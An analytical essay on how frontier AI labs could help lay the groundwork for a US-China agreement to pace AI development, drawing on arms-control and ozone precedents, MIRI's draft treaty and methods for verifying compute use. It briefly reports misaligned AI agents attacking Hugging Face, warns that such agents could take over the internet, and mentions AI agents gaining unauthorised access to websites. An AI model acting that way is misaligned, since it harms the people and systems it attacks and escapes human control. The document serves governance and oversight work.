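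### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Ordinary factories make or use some of the ingredients for these weapons, so inspectors need access to private plants. General John Shalikashvili, then the highest-ranking American officer, said the treaty had "the most intrusive verification provisions of any arms control regime to date" (reprinted in the Congressional Record, 1996).

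Despite this, the Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the treaty for more than a decade. Its 193 members held over 90% of American capacity to produce basic chemicals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The industry followed the negotiations closely to protect its interests and helped test how inspections would work. The Commerce Department also revised its draft reporting forms after companies tried them. Under the final rules, a plant can cover equipment or put away papers unrelated to the inspection, a practice called managed access.

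This help came with weaker inspections. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* complained that Washington had dropped its demand for inspections "any time, anywhere". But companies were not solely responsible for the change, because the armed forces and weapons laboratories also had secrets to protect.

The association also pressed the Senate to ratify. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) reports that one of its leaders said senators were surprised to find the chemical industry behind the treaty. Some owners of smaller businesses testified about the burden the treaty would place on them. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. President Clinton's last-minute assurances to the Republican leader, Trent Lott, probably won more votes than the association did, but the association's support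 made it hard to argue that the treaty would ruin American business.

The chemical companies had little to lose, because they did not sell chemical weapons. The ban would require them to file paperwork and accept occasional inspections. It would have cost them more if the United States had stayed out, since members of the treaty restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The association estimated that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in sales.

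### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. In 1995 governments began to negotiate a protocol that would require countries to declare relevant facilities, admit visitors and allow investigations of suspected violations. GAO, Congress's auditing office, noted in 2000 that the drafts, like the chemical treaty, would require companies to submit information and open their plants, but that negotiators had not settled how detailed the information or how intrusive the access would be.

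American drug makers resisted the plan, especially routine visits to plants that nobody suspected of wrongdoing. Their two main trade associations had supported the chemical treaty, so they did not object to every kind of inspection, but biological inspections could reveal more of their trade secrets. An inspector at a chemical plant can check how many tonnes of a listed substance it makes. At a biological plant, a few drops of bacterial culture can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, and the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon. Inspectors might therefore want to examine a company's strains and production methods, which are also what a competitor would most like to copy.

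In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft protocol, and the negotiations collapsed. Officials said it would endanger commercial and defence secrets without catching determined cheats. The drug makers strengthened the argument about secrets, but the administration was sceptical of arms control in general, and the Pentagon did not want inspectors learning about its biological defence programme. European governments supported a protocol even though some had large drug industries too. Industry opposition may have weakened the text, but it probably wasn't enough to defeat it.

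### The atomic scientists and the Baruch Plan

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had great prestige after the war. They lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. The organisation they formed in late 1945 became the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for the chemical weapons treaty half a century later.

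They also helped produce a concrete international plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. Its main scientific influence was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Inspectors would struggle to tell peaceful uranium work from military work if every country ran its own plants, so the report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and operate all the dangerous plants. Any other plant of that kind would then be proof of a violation, whatever its owners said it was for.

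President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. That December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

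Baruch's terms made agreement harder, but Oppenheimer's version would probably have failed too. Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme and was unlikely to let foreigners run Soviet plants. The scientists could explain the danger to both governments, but neither government needed their permission to continue. The bomb belonged to the American government, so the scientists had nothing of their own to offer to give up. AI lab leaders can offer concessions, such as opening their data centres to inspectors, but unlike the physicists, they have profits to protect.

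### The conditions for useful industry support

The table compares the four cases on five conditions that might explain when industry support matters. For the atomic bomb, the producers were governments.

| Condition | Ozone | Chemical weapons | Biological protocol | Atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Something else to sell | Yes | Yes, their usual products | Yes, their usual products | No |
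| Rules that bind rivals | Yes | Yes | Only for countries that joined | Disputed |
| Inspection that producers can accept | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Willing governments | Most of them | Most of them | Not the United States | Not the Soviet Union |

Having few producers helps but is apparently not essential, since the chemical treaty directly affected more than 300 American companies. Both successful treaties had rules that bound rivals, inspections that producers could accept, and an American government that wanted an agreement. Four cases cannot prove that these conditions are necessary, but they give some idea of where AI is most likely to cause difficulty.

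**Few producers.** Frontier AI largely meets this condition, because an agreement among a handful of American labs and their Chinese rivals could cover most of the field. Open models are the exception. Governments could cut off the supply of CFCs by closing plants, but they could not withdraw a released model by closing the lab that made it.

**Substitutes.** Labs have no substitute that would earn as much as a more capable model. The closest would be a model of similar ability that developers could show to be safe. Dugoua found that a modest but binding treaty led companies to develop what later, stricter versions required. A first limit on AI might similarly increase spending on safety methods. But chemists in 1987 had a short list of promising molecules, and AI researchers have no comparable list of methods for making a superintelligent system safe.

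The absence of a substitute matters more because the expected gains are so large. Suppose a company's business is worth N with no rules, D if only its own country regulates it, and T under a treaty that also binds its rivals. If it thinks domestic rules will come with probability p when there is no treaty, it gains from supporting the treaty when

T > pD + (1 − p)N, or equivalently p > (N − T) ÷ (N − D).

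The values below are invented.

| Company | N | D | T | Support pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical maker without a substitute | 100 | 20 | 60 | 50% |
| Chemical maker with a substitute | 100 | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| AI lab facing a long halt | 1,000 | 20 | 60 | 96% |
| AI lab facing a slower pace | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 25% |

A lab that expected enormous profits would support a long halt only if it were almost certain that its own government would otherwise impose one. It could support a slower pace much more easily, because it would keep most of the profits. Large expected profits are therefore an obstacle mainly to treaties that would take most of them away. The calculation leaves out the lab's own fear of a catastrophe, which would reduce N and make either treaty more attractive to its leader.

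An AI agreement would need to assure American labs that Chinese developers faced the same limits. The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them, and an AI agreement could do the same by restricting access to advanced chips. That penalty would weaken as China learned to make such chips itself, so it would be more useful in an agreement reached soon than in one reached ten years from now.

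Inspecting AI labs would be partly like inspecting chemical plants and partly like inspecting drug makers. A large data centre is hard to hide, and inspectors could measure how much computing takes place there, as they measure tonnes at a chemical plant. But a lab's weights and training methods are as valuable to a competitor as a drug maker's microbial strains. Anthropic's heavy redaction of METR's evidence suggests that labs would resist revealing them to foreign inspectors. Researchers are working on ways to check how a lab uses its chips without exposing its models. The labs could help, as the chemical companies did, by letting people test these checks in their facilities before governments negotiate the details.

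**Willing governments.** Frontier AI is furthest from meeting this condition. The Trump administration opposes a global regulator, and the US and Chinese governments both see military value in AI, as governments did in the atomic bomb but not in refrigerants. Their talks on AI incidents are a start, but neither has offered to limit its own developers.

The ozone case suggests one way for labs to change this. According to the NRDC, the Reagan administration wanted a treaty partly because American companies would otherwise have been the only ones that could not use CFCs. A strict federal law on frontier AI could similarly give Washington a reason to seek the same limits for Chinese labs. It would also raise p for American labs that still opposed an agreement. But Beijing might refuse anyway, and Congress would then face pressure to weaken the law.

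## Preparing an international agreement on the pace of AI

Labs can't negotiate an agreement between the US and China, but they can help lay the groundwork before negotiations, for example by developing verification methods, drafting terms and building public support. In 2026 lab leaders and employees began to ask for this work, and a few labs started on small parts of it.

### What the labs asked for in 2026

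In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable way to pause AI development. Its pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches.

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. It did not ask any lab to slow down or any government to set a limit. It sought only "the option to buy time", which probably made it easier for research heads from competing labs to sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went further in a personal comment, writing that labs should start designing the mechanisms "voluntarily, even before the USG gets involved".

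In September, Amodei proposed three steps. He asked every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, which he called "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". He asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where competition law was an obstacle. And he asked the United States and other democracies to "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible". By November, in his second essay, he was describing this last step as American coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

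Rival leaders endorsed the plan's direction but not any particular limit. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk agreed publicly. According to NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026), Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit as prime minister and now advises Anthropic, said governments should listen when the labs themselves are asking for speed limits.

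Hassabis also used the occasion to recommend his own standards body. In July, he had said that its approach could be "ratcheted up" if necessary, even to the point of coordinating a slowdown among the leading labs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). The Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026) reports that, in talks with other lab leaders, he compared the body's eventual international role to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

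### Promises to slow down if others do

Anthropic's June pledge was a conditional commitment to slow down if others verifiably do the same. The earlier game between two countries helps explain its appeal. The table gives country 1's payoffs when a catastrophe counts as a loss of 30, assuming country 1 can see what country 2 is doing and respond in time.

| Country 1's policy | Country 2 stays at the baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
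|---|---|---|
| Always hold back | 60 | 10 |
| Always accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Hold back only if country 2 does | 60 | 30 |

The conditional policy never does worse than accelerating, and it does better if country 2 holds back. Before slowing down, country 1 would otherwise need to be at least two-thirds confident that country 2 would hold back, but under this policy it only needs assurance that it would notice cheating early enough to respond.

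If a catastrophe costs only 10, a country that accelerates alone earns 70 instead of 60, so it has a reason to cheat. But if the rival has made the same conditional promise and detects the cheating, it starts racing again and the cheat gets 50. Let d be the chance that the rival detects the cheating in time. Cheating is then a bad bet when

50d + 70(1 − d) < 60,

which means when d is above one half. False alarms make the requirement stricter. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country with probability f, and the accusation restarts the race, d has to exceed 0.5 + 0.5f. With a 20% chance of a false alarm, inspectors would need a better than 60% chance of catching a real cheat.

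Tech Trenches called the June promise "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse. The complaint is reasonable, since if a lab has five rivals and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, there is only a 33% chance that all five agree. If the promise took effect once any four had agreed, the chance would be 74%. The Montreal Protocol had a similar rule and came into force after ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. But a rule like this leaves any holdout free to race, so it suits cases where the holdout is well behind or faces a penalty.

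Conditional promises can also fail if everyone waits for someone else to begin. A common start date would solve this. The most valuable promises therefore specify the parties, the limit, the evidence each side will accept and the start date. The labs have not yet made promises this specific.

Even a vague conditional promise is somewhat useful, because governments and rivals learn from it that a lab would accept a joint limit. Schulman said he signed the July statement partly because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. But a lab that means its promise also has a reason to help meet the condition, and practical work on verification is the best evidence that the lab is sincere.

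### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, have drafted a full treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models.

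The main limits apply to the number of computing operations in a training run. The last column below assumes that each chip does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible round figure for a modern AI chip.

| Size of training run | Rule | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited | 1,000 chips for more than 23 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring | Between the other two |
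| Below 10^22 operations | No restriction | 10 chips for less than 23 days |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the one in California's SB 1047. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was trained with about four times as much computing as the limit would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be, and because a run of any given size will produce a more capable model as algorithms improve.

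The draft gives different actors different jobs.

| Actor | Job |
|---|---|
| United States and China | Lead the coalition, sit on its executive council and check each other independently |
| Other governments | Join, or face pressure such as sanctions |
| Intelligence agencies and police | Find existing AI chips |
| Companies | Keep training within the limits and run their chips in monitored data centres |
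| AI researchers | Stop work that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification, and answer inspectors' questions |

Scher and colleagues admit that under their draft agreement, the world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. The draft also provides for disrupting dangerous projects "if needed", which could mean attacking another country's data centres. They accept that governments lack the political will for such an agreement today, so they suggest building up to it in stages.

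They also estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China, without wider enforcement, would gain perhaps a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but they are why the draft covers every country.

Amodei rejects a halt, so he would not sign this draft. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same monitoring as halting it. A lab that wants only a slower pace can therefore help build the inspection system without endorsing MIRI's goal. Barnett, who also works at MIRI and helped write the draft, has an interest in winning such allies, but any limit does require someone to check compliance.

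### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors could start by counting chips. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power. Inspectors could check a government's claims against sales records, satellite images and electricity use. Smuggled chips would be harder to find because they leave few records, and armed forces may refuse to open their data centres. Barnett wants governments to require new chips to report their location securely. He also suggests that small users rent computing power from large cloud companies, so that fewer chips end up in places nobody monitors.

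Inspectors also have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), which they can't do by counting chips. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a developer's account of a training run. The chips would regularly record a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would later describe the run, and inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen segments to see whether they got the same fingerprints.

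If the developer has lied about a share h of the segments and inspectors repeat n of them, the chance of catching the lie is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

If 5% of the account is false, repeating 14 segments gives a 51% chance of catching it, and repeating 50 gives 92%. So a modest amount of checking could raise the chance of detection past the one-half mark in the game above, but only for chips that inspectors know about. Barnett warns that existing monitoring tools are at an early stage and may not withstand an attack by a government. If nobody trusted the tools, countries might have to reveal everything their chips do, or switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off. Switching them off would also take away products people already use.

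Inspectors would need to visit labs as well, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the draft's upper limit in a little over four years, and at the higher rate in about 13 months. The draft therefore also restricts research. Interviews and whistleblower protections would help enforce the restriction, and a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers secretly because there are so few of them. These checks would be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

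The last problem is protecting secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But inspecting AI labs carries a greater risk of theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole product. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Fingerprints help because they reveal nothing useful about the weights, and inspectors could repeat training segments on machines that never leave the lab's building.

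### What only the labs can supply

Governments and universities can study chips without a lab's help, but they have no frontier training runs on which to test inspection tools. In a run on tens of thousands of chips, some chips fail, and engineers restart the run from a saved copy. A tool tested only on small runs with few interruptions might flag these restarts as cheating. Lab engineers could help prevent such false alarms, which make an agreement harder to keep, as the game shows.

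| Task | What labs can supply | What they had supplied by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Inventories of chips they own or rent, and records of power use | Spending totals for investors, but no public inventory |
| Checking training runs | Data centres for tests, engineers and records of real runs | METR's pilot study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Inspecting labs | Access, and staff whom inspectors can interview | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, with restrictions |
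| Protecting secrets | Trials showing what inspectors can manage without seeing | Rules on redaction, negotiated with each evaluator |

There is no public sign that any lab has lent a working data centre to test the tools a treaty would need. The embedded evaluators are the main contribution so far, but they examine a company's safety practices and do not prove to the Chinese government that a training run stayed below a limit. Labs already limit what they show to mostly friendly American and British safety organisations because they worry about trade secrets, and they would resist an inspector from a rival state much more strongly.

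Money is the simplest thing to give. A $100 million fund for verification research would have been less than 0.1% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September. Governments might reasonably doubt tools that one lab had paid for. Several labs could reduce those doubts by giving to an independent fund and letting Chinese and American scientists choose the projects and publish the results.

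### Why early groundwork may be worth more

Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide to in a few years. He describes 15 developments that could prevent them from doing so and judges how reversible each one is.

| How reversible | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | 5 | Better algorithms; release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
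| Difficult | 6 | Chips spreading beyond governments' knowledge; society's dependence on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections |

Creating a dangerous model is one of the five developments that are almost impossible to reverse, even if the developer never releases the model. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that all of them have been deleted. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to monitor small groups of chips everywhere instead of a limited number of large data centres.

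Nobody can say when it will become too late, so Barnett wants governments to act early. He recommends that they track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring tools, require labs to report capabilities and incidents, and talk to rivals. These steps would not slow AI by themselves, and he expects them to cost relatively little.

Waiting might reduce the chance of reaching a workable agreement. Suppose the groundwork takes two years and there is a 20% chance each year that an agreement becomes unworkable. Governments that start now have a 64% chance of finishing in time, and those that start a year later have a 51% chance. These numbers are invented, and Barnett does not estimate the real ones. His case also relies on trends that could change. For example, he acknowledges that job losses or attacks using AI might weaken public support for further development, which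 would make restraint politically easier.

Labs directly control some of the developments that are closing the window for an agreement. Frontier companies publish research on distributed training, which spreads one training run across several sites. If the method improves enough, a developer could train a dangerous model on many clusters that are each too small to require monitoring. A lab could stop publishing this research while still using it itself, and would lose little revenue. Automating AI research also makes the window close sooner, and the labs that call for pacing are among those doing it.

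Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If his estimate is even roughly right, diplomats have less time than they normally take to negotiate a treaty.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on AI's dangers in Woodside, California, in 2023. At a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model prompted quiet discussions before Trump's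 visit to China in May.

On September 25, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. On the term "super intelligence", the ministry said only that it respected Washington's wording. A few days later a ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

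Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that in the next stage, in November, he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the governments were still establishing the incident channel. Neither government appears to have published an agreed definition of an incident or the results of a November round.

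The channel will depend on the labs for information. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. The United States has state reporting laws but no federal one, so American labs could help by sending the federal government prompt reports in a common format before Congress requires them.

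No lab is publicly known to have taken part in the official talks. Anthropic influenced them indirectly by disclosing what Mythos could do, which apparently did more to bring the two governments together than years of general warnings. Anthropic could hardly have planned this effect and can't repeat it at will.

The talks so far do not cover the pace of development. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support, although he says dialogue could build confidence. Exchanging test methods could help more than it seems, because a limit based on capabilities would require both countries to measure them in the same way.

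### The British proposal

Britain is trying to bring in more countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he would use the country's G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On November 30 he named it the Manchester Compact and set out four guardrails in Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

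- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also asked the companies to be transparent and work with Britain's AI Security Institute, which warned the same day that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

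None of the guardrails limits how fast companies develop AI. The most relevant part is Burnham's principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", which could justify a limit on recursive self-improvement if governments agreed on what control required. The institute has promised to propose international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and its proposals may show whether the compact will contain anything inspectors could measure.

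Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before the announcement. Hassabis then backed Burnham on X and called the regulation and governance of AI very important, according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). The endorsement required little of him, since he no longer runs Google DeepMind and did not commit Google to anything. A lab that wanted to help more could offer the institute a data centre for testing its proposed standards.

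The United States and China both belong to the G20, so Burnham can raise the subject with the two governments that matter most. But Trump rejects the global rules Burnham wants, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). The schedule is also slow. Leaders will meet in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*), more than two months after the period in Amodei's warning ends. Burnham wants work to begin at once, and negotiators would need to finish some of it well before the summit.

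### Whether China would comply

Many Americans doubt that China would accept a limit or keep to one. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view any American diplomatic initiative involving limitations" as a trap. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* says it is unclear why China would follow a US-led standards body, especially since Beijing has called for a global organisation open to every country.

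These are good reasons to expect China to reject an American-run system, but they apply less to an agreement in which each side inspects the other, which is why MIRI's draft puts both countries on the council. Beijing would not be the only reluctant party. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, said there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI. The U.S. government opened the dialogue four months later, so official attitudes can change quickly.

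The American lead also gives inspectors some time to detect a secret Chinese project. If both countries froze their models while China was six months behind, such a project would have to run undetected for about six months to catch up, assuming it kept its former speed. A secret American project would be ahead from the first day. By this measure, China has more to fear from cheating than the United States does. American labs could therefore offer to open their data centres to inspectors first, which Beijing has reason to want.

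### Whether export controls undercut the talks

Anthropic asks for cooperation with China while lobbying for tighter limits on what China can buy. Chhabra (2025), who leads the company's national security policy, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap in AI. Anthropic argues in its essay on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supported three export control bills in his November essay.

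The 2024 meeting in Switzerland suggests that this does make an agreement harder to reach. Chinese officials saw the controls as an attempt to hold their country back, and wanted to discuss them instead of runaway AI. If a company that lobbies for those controls also asks for restraint, the request will look to them like part of the same policy.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that export controls and concern about a race "aren't really opposed", because he worries about a race in which the two countries are equally matched. The controls also provide some of what an agreement would need. One of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, much as Barnett recommends for every new chip. MIRI's draft includes export controls against countries outside the coalition.

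But a promise to relax chip export controls might be among the best things the United States can offer China, and Amodei wants to keep the controls in place. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would make chips harder to count. A lab could reduce this conflict by saying which controls it would want lifted if China accepted inspections. The controls would then become part of a bargain, and the lab would give up nothing unless China agreed.

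### Whether labs would weaken the terms

Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, because their leaders tend to believe in building advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from it. Chemical makers helped design inspections they could accept, and AI companies softened parts of the European code. A lab asked to help write a treaty might likewise recommend a threshold just above its next model, or a test it knows it can pass.

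If the labs were left out entirely, inspectors would not see a real training run until after the treaty took effect. A better arrangement is to separate the technical work from the decisions. Labs would provide data centres, engineers and records, and explain what a proposed check might expose or miss. Governments would set the limits and decide who was breaking them. MIRI's draft gives companies no seat on the executive council, though it leaves them plenty of room to lobby their own governments.

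Governments could also ask independent researchers to try to cheat an inspection system that a lab had helped design, and publish how often they succeeded. If the lab had weakened the system on purpose, some of the researchers would probably find the gap. Labs already test their own models in a similar way, by paying outsiders to try to break the safeguards before release.
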